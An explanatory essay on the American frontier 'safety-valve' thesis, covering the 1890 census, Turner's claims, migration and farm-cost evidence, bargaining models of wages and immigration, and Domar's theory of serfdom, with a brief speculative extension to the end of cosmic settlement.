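# The safety-valve thesis, the closing of frontiers, and the end of cosmic settlement

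## What the safety-valve thesis claims

The safety-valve thesis is the claim that an open frontier reduced social conflict in the settled society behind it. The name comes from the valve that lets steam out of a boiler before the pressure bursts it. Nineteenth-century Americans applied this image to the cheap land of the West. Workers and farmers with a grievance could move there, which gave employers and politicians in the East a reason to treat those who stayed more gently. If the thesis is right, conflict should grow once the land is gone.

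A *frontier* in this sense is the edge of settlement, beyond which newcomers can take up resources at low cost. Calling it "open" reflects the settlers' point of view, because past frontiers were usually already inhabited. Native nations lived along the whole length of the American frontier.

### The census statement of 1890

The US Census Office treated the frontier as a line on a map. The historian David Wrobel notes in *The Closing Gates of Democracy* (1991) that the Office's report on the 1880 count included maps of the line for every census since 1790. The Superintendent of the Census ended the practice after the 1890 count. He wrote that the country had had a frontier of settlement until 1880, but that scattered pockets of settlers had since broken up the empty area so thoroughly that "there can hardly be said to be a frontier line", and that future reports would omit the subject. His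 statement appeared in *Extra Census Bulletin* No. 2 (1891), a short publication on population density that is remembered mainly because a historian quoted it two years later.

According to the Census Office's *Compendium of the Eleventh Census*, printed in 1892, land with fewer than two inhabitants to the square mile was "regarded as unsettled", as in earlier census reports. The Office left towns of 8,000 people or more out of the calculation. Land with two to six people to the square mile, a density the Office associated with grazing and widely scattered farms, counted as settled, so a county of cattle ranches with three people to the square mile lay behind the frontier. Secondary accounts disagree about the threshold. The Census Bureau's *Following the Frontier Line, 1790 to 1890* (2012) puts the edge of the "generally settled area" at six people per square mile, while an archived Census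 Bureau version of the same page gives the official limit as two.

By that threshold, more than a million square miles, roughly 36 percent of the country excluding Alaska, were still unsettled in 1890, the year the frontier supposedly ended. The settled area had grown from 1,569,570 square miles in 1880 to 1,947,285 in 1890, an advance the Census Office called unprecedented, but the country without Alaska covered 3,025,600 square miles. The Superintendent had announced the end of a continuous *line*, and plenty of thinly settled land remained behind, between and beyond the pockets of settlement. Lang and Popper (1995), in *Progress of the Nation*, applied the same density method to later censuses and described an "enduring" American frontier.

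Much of that remaining land was poor. The Census Office described a belt running through Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas where crops failed in dry years. Settlers had poured in during a run of wet years in the early 1880s. When the rain failed, thousands of families left for Oklahoma and the Rocky Mountains. The population of Kansas fell from about 1.52 million in the state's own count of 1888 to 1.43 million in the federal count of 1890.

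Density also leaves out ownership, on which the safety-valve argument depends. From here on, *closure* means the point at which a newcomer can no longer take up any resources without displacing a recognised holder. An empty plain is closed if a railroad holds the title, and a valley with three ranches to the square mile is still open if a newcomer can claim the next plot for free. 1890 is therefore a convenient but rather imprecise date for American closure. The holders that the law recognised also may not have had the best claim. The Census Bureau notes that its figures before 1900 do not include "Indians not taxed", so some of the people living on the "unsettled" land were not counted.

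### Turner's two claims

Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who quoted the bulletin, was 31 and teaching at the University of Wisconsin. He opened a paper with the quotation at a meeting of the American Historical Association in Chicago on 12 July 1893, and later reprinted the paper as the first chapter of his essay collection *The Frontier in American History* (Turner, 1920). His argument is best read as two claims, one much broader than the other.

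The broad claim concerns American character and institutions. Most American historians of the day traced the country's institutions to "germs" carried over from medieval Germany by way of England. Turner replied that the land had shaped them more. Settlers arrived at each new frontier with European habits, found them useless there, fell back on simpler ways of living, and then built a society that only partly resembled the old one. The process began again every time the frontier moved west. Turner attributed several national traits to this repetition: restlessness, practical inventiveness, a dislike of being governed, and a strong individualism "working for good and for evil". He attributed democracy to it too. New western states entered the Union with wide voting rights, and the older states had to respond because the West was attracting their people. He wrote that New York's western counties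 forced a wider franchise on the state's constitutional convention in 1821.

Turner had mixed views of all this. In the same essay, he blames frontier individualism for lax public administration, wildcat banking and repeated agitation for paper money, and he notes that soldiers and settlers won each successive frontier through a series of wars with Native peoples.

The narrower claim is about labour, and it barely appears in what Turner wrote in 1893. He did write then that free land, while it lasted, gave people the opportunity for a "competency" (enough property to live on independently), and that this economic power secured political power. He also called the frontier a "gate of escape", but he meant escape from "the bondage of the past", or custom. He gave the phrase a more economic sense in *Contributions of the West to American Democracy* (1903), where he wrote that people could escape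 to the frontier whenever capital pressed upon labour in the East or political restraints pressed upon the mass of people. Men "would not accept inferior wages" and permanent subordination, he argued, while free land was available.

That passage is the best-known form of the safety-valve thesis. It doesn't clearly separate two ideas, that some workers go west and that others stay but refuse bad terms because they could go. The historian Ray Allen Billington reviewed the controversy 65 years after the Chicago paper, in *How The Frontier Shaped The American Character*, published in American Heritage. He adds that, on Turner's account, the frontier should have drawn the most workers during depressions, when the East had the most displaced workers. This makes the first idea easier to test.

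The broad claim, about character, and the narrow one, about labour, could each be true without the other. Pioneers might have become individualists even if none of them had ever worked in a mill, and western land might have raised Eastern mill hands' wages without changing anyone's character. Arguments about "the Turner thesis" often switch between the two claims. Only the labour claim and its political implications matter for the question of conflict.

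Turner was cautious about what would follow the closing of the frontier. In 1893 he called it rash to suppose that American expansion had stopped, and he expected Americans to seek a wider field for their energy, though never again with such gifts of free land. By his presidential address to the same association, which drew on figures for 1910, he had grown more anxious. He said that population was already pressing on the food supply and that capital was concentrating in billion-dollar organisations. He was describing a society under strain more than predicting revolt.

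### The thesis before Turner

Turner gave an old idea its most memorable wording. Benjamin Franklin made the wage argument in 1751, writing in *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind* that labour would stay expensive in America because a hired man soon saved enough to start his own farm. Franklin was explaining high wages and fast population growth, and said little about social peace.

In an 1805 letter, Thomas Jefferson wrote that American workmen would remain as independent as American farmers as long as vacant land lay within reach, because if other classes tried to push them down to bare subsistence, they would leave to farm. Turner made nearly the same claim about labour 98 years later. Turner quotes Jefferson's plan to lay off new states "range after range", with each range to follow when the last was full. In 1836, the German-American writer Francis Grund expected settlement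 to continue until a physical barrier stopped it.

The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel asked why the United States lacked Europe's tensions. In his Berlin lectures on the philosophy of history in the 1820s, he argued that a proper state arises only when a society has distinct classes and extremes of wealth and poverty, so that large numbers of people can no longer satisfy their needs in the accustomed way. America was not under that pressure, he thought, because colonisation of the Mississippi plains relieved its main source of discontent. He remarked that the French Revolution would not have happened if the forests of Germany had still existed. He expected America to become comparable with Europe once its space had filled and its people pressed back upon one another. Hegel's version covers a whole political order, where Franklin's covered only a labour market, and it forecasts what will happen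 when the frontier closes.

In the 1840s reformers turned the idea into a programme. George Henry Evans, an English-born printer and labour editor in New York, founded the National Reform Association in 1844 to demand free farms for settlers. He reasoned that every surplus worker who left the city raised the wages of those who remained, and he wanted a legal limit on holdings to stop speculators from buying up the land first. Horace Greeley, who had been urging the city's unemployed to go west since the depression that began in 1837, brought the cause to a national audience as editor of the *New-York Tribune*. Employers opposed free land because they feared a shortage of workers. Both sides therefore believed that the valve would work, but their belief does not show that it raised wages.

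The Homestead Act of 1862 was the result. It offered 160 acres of public land, for a small fee, to a settler who lived on the plot and farmed it for five years. Within a decade, critics complained that the land was running out, and especially that the wrong people were getting it. The economist Henry George argued in an 1871 pamphlet that the population was growing by 24 percent a decade while 450 million tillable acres remained, and that within a generation Americans would be astonished at the waste. His case study was California, a new and thinly populated state where, he said, a small class of landlords already held the public domain. He feared that the resulting class divisions would eventually destroy American democracy. George was describing a frontier closed by private ownership, years before the Census Office reported it closed on the basis of population density.

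The journalist Charles Nordhoff gave the most careful version of the thesis in 1875. Cheap land, he wrote in a passage quoted by Wrobel, had been "an important safety-valve" for the discontents of people without capital. He conceded that perhaps only one poor labourer in a thousand ever took advantage of it, but argued that the other 999 were more contented because knowing they could leave made their situation feel like "one of choice and not of compulsion". George wrote similarly in *Progress and Poverty* that the public domain gave hope even to city dwellers who had never thought of settling on it. This psychological claim is hard to test, because the effect of knowing that land is available need not show up in migration records. Nordhoff added that once the land had filled, America could not avoid the troubles of Europe.

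Such warnings of trouble after closure multiplied in the 1880s and were common well before the Superintendent's bulletin. The economist Edward Peters calculated in 1883 that the number of farms larger than 1,000 acres had increased from 3,720 to 28,578 in ten years. The following year Thomas Donaldson, a member of the federal Public Land Commission, claimed that only five million acres of purely agricultural land in the West were still publicly owned, a figure that Wrobel calls erroneous.

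### Four claims to test

Taken apart, the thesis comes to four claims. Each needs its own evidence.

1. **Discontented people left.** This is the *direct valve*: the people with the grievance are the people who move. If it worked as Turner supposed, the records should show urban wage-earners among the settlers, and more of them in bad years.
2. **Those who stayed gained better terms.** This is the *indirect valve*, which improves the wages or conditions of people who never move. It could work because employers feared losing workers, or because farm families who would otherwise have crowded into the cities went west and left the urban labour market less full.
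3. **Protest at home weakened.** The likely organisers of strikes and parties may have been among those who left, or those who remained may have had less to protest about, or, as Nordhoff thought, the mere possibility of leaving may have soothed them.
4. **Conflict rose after closure.** Here the evidence has to be a comparison of before and after, or of places that closed at different times.

The second claim can hold even if the first fails. Billington, for example, rejected the direct valve for factory workers but accepted an indirect one. The third does not necessarily follow from the second, since workers with the means to leave can also risk making demands. The fourth is the easiest to believe on bad evidence. The United States after 1890 had a severe depression, mass immigration and very large corporations, so a rise in strikes during those years would not by itself show that a lack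 of available land had caused it.

### Outside options and zero-sum bargaining

The indirect valve rests on a piece of bargaining theory. A party's *outside option* is what it can get by walking away from the bargain. Suppose that an hour of a baker's assistant's work brings the bakery $25, and that a supermarket down the road would pay her $18. She will refuse anything below $18, the owner will refuse anything above $25, and if they split the difference she earns $21.50. If the supermarket shuts and her next-best alternative is worth only $10 an hour, splitting the difference gives her $17.50. She loses $4 an hour, although her work is as good as before and she never intended to work at the supermarket.

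Open land could help an Eastern labourer bargain for higher wages by giving him an alternative to his job, but only to the extent that he could use it. A farm he could not afford to reach or equip gave him little bargaining power unless his employer mistakenly thought he could take it up.

Bargaining is *zero-sum* when one side can gain only what the other loses. Dividing the $25 is zero-sum, since each extra dollar for the assistant comes out of the owner's share. If a new oven raises the takings to $35 an hour, both can be better off than before. A quarrel that closes the shop makes both worse off, so the choice between agreeing and fighting isn't zero-sum even when the split is. A frontier improves the weaker side's outside option, and it enlarges the total to be divided by bringing new resources into use. Closing the frontier ends both benefits. Invention can still enlarge the total,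 as it did in the United States after 1890, which is one reason the American case may understate what closure would do to a society with nothing left to invent.

Such a society is conceivable on a much larger scale. The *reachable universe* is all the matter that a craft leaving now, and travelling slower than light, could ever reach despite cosmic expansion. It is enormous but finite, so the settlement of space must end even if nothing else stops it first. By then, society may also have reached *technological maturity*, the state in which nearly all physically possible technology has been developed and further invention adds little. If every reachable resource also had a holder, nobody could leave for unclaimed territory and the total to be divided would hardly grow, whether the parties were human groups or humans and AI systems. Franklin, Evans and Turner were writing about farms and wages.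 Extending their reasoning to that situation is an inference, which depends first on which of the four claims hold up on the frontier they knew.

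## Did discontented workers move to the frontier?

The direct valve is the easiest of the four claims to check, because it concerns who moved. In the mid-1930s, when the question had become political, historians began looking seriously for Eastern wage-earners among the settlers. *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) names President Franklin Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace among the politicians who cited the loss of free land as a reason for new economic legislation. If free land had never helped wage-earners much, that argument would need a different historical basis.

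### The critics' search for migrants

Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison published the first serious test, *The Wage-Earner in the Westward Movement*, in two parts in 1935 and 1936. They knew the best method would be to take the names of wage-earners from one federal census and search for them in the next, but they thought this impractical. Instead, they searched western newspapers for the names of people who had come from a handful of New England towns. They concluded that urban labourers made up too small a part of the westward movement to detect. Sixty years later, in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America*, Joseph P. Ferrie (1997) carried out the census search they had given up and described their approach as largely anecdotal.

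The newspaper evidence is weak because an editor in Iowa might well report the arrival of a merchant from Massachusetts but had little reason to report that of a labourer. Joseph Schafer, who defended the thesis at the time, complained that Goodrich and Davison admitted how widely Americans had believed in the safety valve and then rejected it for lack of newspaper evidence. His reply appears in a Japanese review of the controversy by Kobayashi (小林, 1962), *いわゆる「安全弁説」《Safety Valve Theory》について(2)*, which also sets out the critics' evidence in detail.

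Murray Kane (1936) argued that labourers would have stayed in the East because they were too poor to save the cost of moving and did not know how to farm. Contemporary accounts support the second point. The *New-York Tribune*, which had done much to promote free land, warned in 1857 that nobody raised in a city could move to a farm at thirty or forty and become an efficient farmer straight away. George Geddes, an agricultural expert, said that hardly anyone had succeeded by going directly from city life to farming and relying on his own unskilled hands.

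This is probably the weaker of Kane's two objections. As Ferrie points out, even critics of the thesis conceded that many people in American cities were a generation or less away from farming. The economics paper *In Support of the Turner Hypothesis for the 19th Century American West* (2018) answers recent versions of the objection with evidence on net nutrition, meaning the nutrition left over after the body meets the demands of work and illness. Net nutrition on the Central Plains improved during the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and rural farm workers did better than other Americans. People on the Plains evidently learned to feed themselves, but these findings don't show how many of them had ever worked in a mill.

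### What a farm cost

Poverty was the more serious obstacle. Clarence Danhof's *Farm-Making Costs and the "Safety Valve"* (1941) examines what settlers had to pay in the 1850s. The federal government's minimum price for land at auction was $1.25 an acre, but of the land it disposed of in that decade, it sold only about a quarter to individuals. It granted another quarter to individuals, mostly for military service, and the rest went to states and to canal and railroad companies. The Illinois Central Railroad charged an average of $11.50 an acre. Even a settler who bought land at the federal minimum still had most of his spending ahead of him, according to figures Kobayashi takes from Danhof.

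| Item | Cost in the 1850s |
|---|---|
| 40 acres at $1.25 an acre | $50 |
| Breaking 40 acres of prairie with a plough | about $100 |
| Fencing 40 acres, with timber close by | $112–224 |
| Seed wheat for 40 acres | $40–80 |
| Wagon, harness and hand tools | about $100 |
| Horse, pigs and poultry | $150–200 |
| Log cabin | $25–100 |
| A family's keep in the first year | about $100 |

These items add up to between $677 and $954. A cheap railway ticket from Boston to St Louis cost another $13 in 1855, and a family that arrived in summer or autumn usually had to wait a year and a half for its first harvest. Danhof put the bare minimum at $1,000. An ordinary labourer earned less than a dollar a day, so even with steady work six days a week he made little more than $300 a year. Danhof doubted he could save more than $50 of it. At that rate he would have needed twenty years to save enough to leave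 wage labour.

Land was a small part of the cost of starting a farm. William Oliver, in *Costs of Starting a Farm in Illinois in 1843*, allowed $100 for 80 acres, $200 for breaking the soil and $288 for making, hauling and building fences. The Homestead Act of 1862 therefore removed one of the smaller costs. After the Act, one settler estimated that a couple with two children would need $690, even with free land and no house. The largest items were tools at $150, then oxen, a wagon, seed and the journey at $100 each.

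Danhof's minimum may be somewhat high. Of the 31 contemporary estimates he collected, 11 were below $1,000, including one of $550 for a 40-acre farm in Illinois. But many of the low estimates are incomplete, and the cheapest, $277 for 40 acres in Michigan, excludes the land. Part of the cost was also labour priced at the going rate, and a settler with time to spare could split his own rails instead of paying for the work. Ferrie adds that many common labourers built up substantial savings, in savings banks or in the value of their homes, and that they could start farming without buying a farm. A labourer could rent first and buy later, and between 15 and 24 percent of farmers in four counties of Iowa and Illinois were tenants.

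Even so, the costs help explain why farmers had the advantage over mill hands. Danhof noted that Eastern farmers commonly raised the money to go west by selling their farms. A mill hand usually had nothing comparable to sell.

### Shannon and the peanut roaster

Fred Shannon went further than the other critics in *The Homestead Act and the Labor Surplus* (1936) and *A Post-Mortem on the Labor-Safety-Valve Theory* (1945). He argued that Americans moved from farm to farm, and later from farm to city, but rarely from city to farm. In the 1860 census, migrants from 30 of the 34 states had mostly settled in states next to the one where they were born. Between 1870 and 1890, the country's industrial population doubled while its agricultural population grew by 45 percent. Unemployment persisted even though homesteads were available, and Shannon cited a rate of almost 30 percent in Massachusetts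 in 1884–85.

Shannon also doubted that homesteading had created many farms. According to *The Historiography of the Homesteaders*, a summary for British school pupils, he calculated that only a third of the people who staked a claim before 1890 completed the process. By June 1890 the government had granted 372,659 homesteads, which covered about 3.5 percent of the land west of the Mississippi. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo disputed this account in *Homesteading the Plains* (2017). They found that between 55 and 63 percent of claimants before 1900 gained title, and that homesteading accounted for two-thirds of the new farms west of Missouri between 1863 and 1900. If they are right, the Homestead Act was much more effective at creating farms than Shannon thought. This does little to support the direct safety valve, though, because a farmer's son from Ohio was probably better able to complete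 a claim than a weaver from Lowell.

Shannon's unemployment figures are also inconclusive. High unemployment in Massachusetts shows that migration did not cure it, but the rate might have been higher without migration. His argument about depressions is stronger. If Turner was right, migration should have been greatest then. Shannon suggested calling the valve the whistle on a peanut roaster, arguing that it released only a few workers when economic pressure was low and failed when pressure was high.

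Goodrich and Davison disputed Turner's claim that workers themselves left for the frontier, but they accepted that the movement of farmers had tended to raise industrial wages, which could have happened even if the workers stayed.

### Following men from one census to the next

By the 1980s, indexes to the 1850 census had made it practical to search for particular households. In *Household Migration and Rural Settlement in the United States, 1850–1860* (1989), Richard Steckel searched the 1850 census for a sample of households headed by men in 1860. His results supported critics of the safety-valve thesis. Only 9.5 percent of the migrants to the frontier had lived outside rural places in 1850, whereas towns with at least 2,500 residents held 21.5 percent of all free people outside the West.

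Steckel's method of searching back to 1850 skewed his sample. A man who had his own household in 1850 was much easier to find than a nineteen-year-old lodging with his employer. Men in their thirties made up 44.9 percent of the sample, and men under 25 only 3.7 percent. Young single men were the most likely to move, and Steckel acknowledged that his sample captured little of their mobility.

Ferrie searched in the other direction, starting with a public sample of the 1850 census and looking for each man in the handwritten returns of 1860, so a man did not need his own household in 1850 to be in the sample. He found 4,938 of them. Of these, 46.3 percent had been under 25 in 1850, almost the same as the 47.2 percent among free males aged 10 to 65 nationwide. The Census Office's thinly settled counties contained too few people to study, so he defined the frontier as everything west of 90 degrees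 longitude, a line that runs through Wisconsin and Illinois.

Ferrie found that labourers from towns of 10,000 people or more made up a larger share of the migrants to the frontier than of his whole sample. These are the towns where one would expect to find the workers Turner had in mind. For urban places of all sizes taken together, his results agree with Steckel's. Of the men who moved to the frontier, 24 percent had lived in urban places, compared with 33 percent of the whole sample. Labourers from urban places made up 27 percent of the labourers who moved and 29 percent of all labourers.

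Ferrie then estimated how much each characteristic affected a man's chance of moving. About 7.7 percent of the men went to the frontier during the decade. Other things being equal, labourers in general were 2.9 percentage points less likely to go than rural craftsmen and white-collar workers, but labourers from towns of 10,000 or more were 2.7 points more likely. Men were also more likely to go if they were younger, lived closer to the frontier, or had already moved between states.

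Moving seems to have made the migrants wealthier. Their real-estate wealth grew about 45 percent more than that of comparable men who stayed, although the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 84 percent. Ferrie also found *negative selection*, meaning that the people who left were worse than average at building wealth. He estimates that the stayers would have done better than the migrants whether everyone had stayed in the East or everyone had moved to the frontier. This matters for the safety-valve thesis because a frontier that attracted the most capable workers would have drawn away people who were likely to prosper anyway, whereas the migrants in Ferrie's sample had more to gain from an alternative to staying.

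### How far to trust the 1850s result

Only 24 of the 358 migrants to the frontier in Ferrie's sample were labourers from towns of 10,000 or more people, so a few mistaken matches between the two censuses could change the result for urban labourers.

This result also disappears in Ferrie's fuller model, which, unlike the simpler one, allows for the likelihood that a man moves because he expects to gain. Once the expected gain in wealth is included, labourers from large towns are no more likely to go than the comparison group. That gain may mostly explain the earlier result. The fuller model predicts especially large proportional gains for labourers who left large towns. Multiplying that extra gain by the model's estimate of how strongly men responded to gains gives about 5.5 percentage points of extra migration, close to the 5.6 points that separated large-town labourers from other labourers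 in the simpler model. On this reading, large-town labourers did leave more often, and they left because they had more to gain, which is how a safety valve should work. This is an inference from Ferrie's coefficients, and the predicted gains depend on the same 24 men.

Ferrie's definition of the frontier is another difficulty, because it includes all of California and Louisiana. A labourer who left Brooklyn for the docks of San Francisco or New Orleans therefore counts as a frontier migrant. The 1850s were also the decade after the discovery of gold in California. Ferrie got similar results with two other definitions, one of them limited to counties that had entered the census since 1840, but none of the three requires a migrant to have taken up land. Moving west for a better wage is still an escape from a bad job in the East, but Jefferson and Turner described an escape to an independent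 farm.

The economist Daniel MacDonald points out in *Internal Migration and Sectoral Shift in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (2021) that linked censuses cannot detect return migration. A man who went to Iowa in 1852, lost his savings and was back in Boston by 1860 looks as if he had never left. If failed settlers went home more often than successful ones, the records will understate how many people moved to the frontier and overstate how well they did there.

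Linking also tends to lose immigrants, perhaps because so many of them shared the same few surnames. Only 3.4 percent of the men in MacDonald's sample for 1870 to 1880 were foreign-born, compared with about 14.4 percent of the population in 1870. Immigrants did much of the industrial work in the Northeast, so a sample that has too few of them is weakest for the workers in question.

The simple averages are less favorable to the frontier than the 45 percent figure. Ferrie compared 196 men who stayed in Eastern towns of 10,000 or more with 20 men who left such towns for Iowa and the Far West. The migrants' average real-estate holdings rose from $30 to $680, and the stayers' from $709 to $2,770. The migrants started with almost nothing and gained far more in proportion, but the stayers gained about three times as many dollars.

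Ferrie's evidence for the 1860s is thinner still. By the end of that decade, 5.4 percent of the men in this comparison had gone to the frontier, down from 9.3 percent in the 1850s, and the migrants' average real-estate wealth had fallen by $596. He suggests that the Civil War may have disrupted migration, and that settlers were by then reaching drier prairie. But he is comparing only 20 migrants from the 1850s with 16 from the 1860s, and the later group came only from three counties around New York City. Before leaving, the later migrants had owned an average of $3,448 in real estate, more than their neighbours who stayed, so they can hardly have been struggling labourers. With only 16 men, though, a few rich ones could account for the whole average.

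Ferrie calls his results "too weak a lever to overturn a century of scholarship" but asks for a thorough re-evaluation of the critics' case.

### Movement between farms and into factories

Later research has not shown a large flow from Eastern factories to Western farms. MacDonald reviews linked-census studies and reports that the most common move was from one rural place to another. Hall and Ruggles (2004) found that the most common move was specifically from farm to farm. Several of these studies also support Ferrie's conclusion that people on the frontier had better chances of advancement than people in Eastern cities. The frontier therefore seems to have offered a real opportunity, which farm people were best placed to take.

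In his own study of New England between 1850 and 1880, MacDonald found that many people moved in the opposite direction, from farms to manufacturing towns. Earlier researchers had classed many small manufacturing towns as rural because their residents lived too far apart. When MacDonald counted every New England town of more than 2,500 people as urban, the urban share of the region's population in 1850 rose from 30 to about 51 percent, and many moves that had looked rural proved to be moves to mill towns. Among farm workers who migrated to places in New England, about 16 percent stayed in agriculture and twice as many switched to manufacturing.

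### Who could use the valve, and when

The evidence supports only a small direct safety valve, which varied by period. For the early republic, the genealogies of nine American families suggest that the middle class made better use of the frontier than the poor did. The best evidence for Turner concerns unskilled men from the larger towns in the 1850s. Even then the outflow was modest. Over ten years, 9.3 percent of men of all occupations left Ferrie's large towns, or less than one percent a year. Irish immigrants were arriving in large numbers at the same time and soon filled whatever room the migrants left in the labour market. Still, the flow was well above the one poor labourer in a thousand that Nordhoff had supposed.

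There is only slight evidence of a decline in the 1860s. The case for the direct valve is weakest for 1870 to 1890, when warnings about the end of free land were multiplying. Shannon's totals suggest that cities were gaining people faster than farms, and no linked sample described here isolates urban labourers who went west in those years.

Access to the frontier differed more clearly between groups than between decades. Farm families with property to sell could move there most easily. Rural labourers also went in some numbers, and made up 108 of the 147 labourers among Ferrie's migrants. Unskilled men in large towns had a small but real chance of moving, which was best for those who were young and had some savings. Ferrie's sample does not include enslaved workers, who could not choose to leave.

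None of this evidence directly tests Turner's point about depressions, because censuses taken ten years apart cannot show whether a man left in a good year or a bad one. But Danhof's cost estimates make Shannon's answer more likely, since a labourer who had lost his job was spending the savings he needed to move.

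## Did open land improve the terms of those who stayed?

If the indirect valve worked, a weaver in Lowell could gain from land in Illinois without moving there. The small number of mill hands who went west therefore does not settle whether the frontier helped those who stayed.

### How an alternative raises a wage

A simple formula for dividing the gains from a bargain shows how an alternative that a worker never takes up can still affect her pay:

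w = r + b(y − r)

Here w is the wage, r is the worker's outside option, and y is the value of what she produces. The *surplus*, y − r, is what the two sides gain in total by working together instead of parting, assuming the employer would get nothing without her. Her share of the surplus is b, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects her bargaining strength. The baker's assistant who split the difference with the owner had a b of 0.5.

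Suppose a worker's output y is 100, her outside option r is 60, and her share b of the surplus is 0.3. The surplus is 40, so she gets 60 plus 12, or 72. If r falls to 30, the surplus grows to 70, but she gets only 30 plus 21, or 51. Her employer gains the 21 she loses, although she produces as much as before. In general, each unit lost from the outside option lowers the wage by 1 − b. If b were 0.9, the same fall in r would reduce the wage only from 96 to 93. Open land therefore matters most to workers with little other bargaining power.

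As long as r is below y, the wage in this formula never drops below r. Followers of Henry George similarly described free land as a floor under wages, as *Closure of the American Frontier* summarises. But Danhof's figures showed that few labourers could afford to start a farm, so for most of them r was the wage at another mill or building site.

The frontier could still raise that wage, even if the people who moved west had never worked in a mill. If farm families went west instead of into the towns, town employers had fewer applicants. The mill across the river then had to pay more to fill its places. Its offer was the weaver's outside option, so the weaver's own employer might have to pay more too.

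### The case that Eastern wages must have been higher

This reasoning revived the safety-valve thesis in the late 1950s, after Shannon's attack had persuaded most historians to abandon it. In *Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism*, Murphy and Zellner (1959) accepted that workers' opportunities in farming had not been very great, but defended the thesis on the basis of growth in the whole economy. As the frontier advanced, it repeatedly added a "slab", their term for a given quantity of resources spread over an area. They called this pattern *sequential growth*.

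The quality of each slab of land mattered as well as its size. Murphy and Zellner stressed that the American West had "broad production possibilities", so it could support cities and industries as well as farms. They quoted the economist Benjamin Higgins, who pointed to Chicago, Detroit, Kansas City and St Louis and observed that Australia's frontier had produced no cities away from the coast. They thought Russia's advancing frontier had generally not brought in such land. New cities could improve the outside option of workers who could never have run a farm, because those workers might still have found jobs in a place like Chicago.

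Ellen von Nardroff defended the thesis along similar lines in *The American Frontier as a Safety Valve* (1962). As Ferrie summarises the shared argument, because some Easterners moved west, urban wages in the East must have been higher than they would otherwise have been, whoever the migrants were. This would fail only if markets for both labour and goods were completely separate between regions and between farming and industry. Economists call this a *general equilibrium* argument because it follows a change through all the connected markets, not only the one where it began.

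The exception for complete separation would apply only if farmers' children never took factory jobs and Western grain never reached Eastern shops. MacDonald documented New England farm workers moving into manufacturing, which rules out the first condition.

Partial separation is more plausible, and it would have weakened the effect without removing it. Distance and thin settlement kept Western labour markets partly separate from the rest of the country until the 1890s. The general equilibrium argument therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It is consistent with the frontier having raised Eastern wages by 20 percent or by one percent, and even with wages having fallen, provided that they would have fallen further without the West.

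Ferrie reports that this view has largely prevailed in the debate over whether the frontier mattered. He adds that it leaves open how the labour market adjusted, how large a gain people needed before they would move, and how long the process lasted.

Open land could also hurt workers in the East. Tattersall (1958), in *The Turner Thesis in the Light of Recent Research in Economic History*, notes that new Western regions at first harmed Eastern agriculture. A New England farmer who could not compete with Western wheat might go west, but he might also look for work in a mill and add to the competition for jobs there. Tattersall nevertheless judged the overall effect on the East to be overwhelmingly favourable, because the West created new opportunities for Eastern investment and eventually helped manufacturing to grow. In the wage formula, this would be a rise in y. If r stays at 60 and y rises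 from 100 to 120, the wage rises from 72 to 78.

The case is weaker for bad years. Murphy and Zellner claimed that sequential growth had made slumps shorter and milder, relieving critical situations for labour. *Sequential Growth and the Development of American Unionism* (Bolino, 1960) disputes both this claim and their view that sequential growth was largely responsible for keeping union membership low. Tattersall's account of Western development gives another reason to doubt that slumps were milder. Railways and canals could not be built in small pieces, and investors' hopes ran ahead of demand, so investment repeatedly overshot. When raw material prices fell, investment stopped, land sales declined and an immature banking system made the slump worse. The frontier could thus have raised the average wage over several decades while making some slumps deeper.

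### Did immigration cancel the gain?

High wages in the United States attracted workers from Europe, and their arrival pushed wages back down. The easier it was to cross the Atlantic, the less of the wage gain survived.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the frontier raises an American worker's outside option, r, from 30 to 60, and so her wage from 51 to 72. A European mill hand earns 50 at home and regards the cost of moving as equivalent to 15, so he will leave for any American wage above 65. If enough Europeans are in his position, they will keep arriving, and competition for jobs will keep lowering r, until r reaches 50 and the wage falls to 65. The American worker keeps 14 of the 21 she had gained. If cheaper passage reduces the cost of moving to 5, immigration continues until the wage is 55, and she keeps only 4.

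Conditions moved closer to the cheap-passage case over the nineteenth century. Tattersall writes that no other period had so few institutional restrictions on the international movement of labour, capital and goods, and that better ships reduced fares. Mass immigration to the United States continued until 1924. He also cites the labour economist John Commons, who thought that immigration had impeded the growth of trade unions. If so, immigration reduced b as well as r. In the example with r at 50, a fall in b from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the wage from 65 to 60.

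Even if this objection is correct, the frontier could still have supported Eastern wages. Immigrants who came because wages were high are evidence that wages were high. Many others came because of trouble at home. Irish families who fled the famine of the 1840s, for example, would probably have left whether or not Iowa was open to settlers. With less land to the west, the same number of arrivals would have competed for fewer opportunities, and Eastern wages would have fallen further.

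The objection does change the answer to the question of who benefited. If European workers could move freely, much of the gain went to those who made the crossing, and some went to those who stayed in Europe and faced less competition there. Murphy and Zellner thought the effects on the wider Atlantic economy were probably very important, but they left them out of their paper. If open land raised wages a little in Boston, Cork and Hamburg, the effect would be difficult to detect in Boston alone.

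For free workers in the American North, then, the indirect valve very probably worked in the direction its defenders claimed. The size of the effect remains uncertain, and immigration must have reduced it.

### Why free land can lead to serfdom

Russia also had an enormous frontier, but its peasants lost their freedom as it opened. Domar offered an explanation in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), a working paper he published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He argued that abundant land makes workers expensive, which gives landowners who cannot afford free workers a strong reason to take away their freedom.

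His simplest model has only land and labour, with good land available everywhere. Suppose that a peasant family grows 100 bushels of grain on free land and needs 50 to survive. Anyone who wants the family to work for him must let it keep at least 100 bushels, because it could grow that much on its own. That leaves nothing for him, so the country will consist of family farms.

Now suppose the government wants to support a class of landowners who do not work, so it gives them all the land. Families can no longer farm for themselves. But land is so plentiful that every owner has empty fields, and each can gain by luring families away from his neighbours. If one owner lets a family keep 80 bushels, another will offer 90. Competition pushes the family's share back up towards 100, and the owners still earn very little.

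The owners' income becomes secure only when the government forbids the families to move. Owners then stop competing for them, and each can take everything above the 50 bushels that keep a family alive. Domar notes that Russian serfs survived, and even increased in number, while working for themselves half the time or less. Their labour must have been quite productive, despite poor tools and little capital.

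He concluded from this that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers but no large class of landlords living on rent. Seventeenth-century Russia had plentiful land and a landlord class, and its peasants were serfs, legally bound to their lords. By about 1300, Western Europe had landlords and a growing number of free peasants, but it was so crowded that land was scarce.

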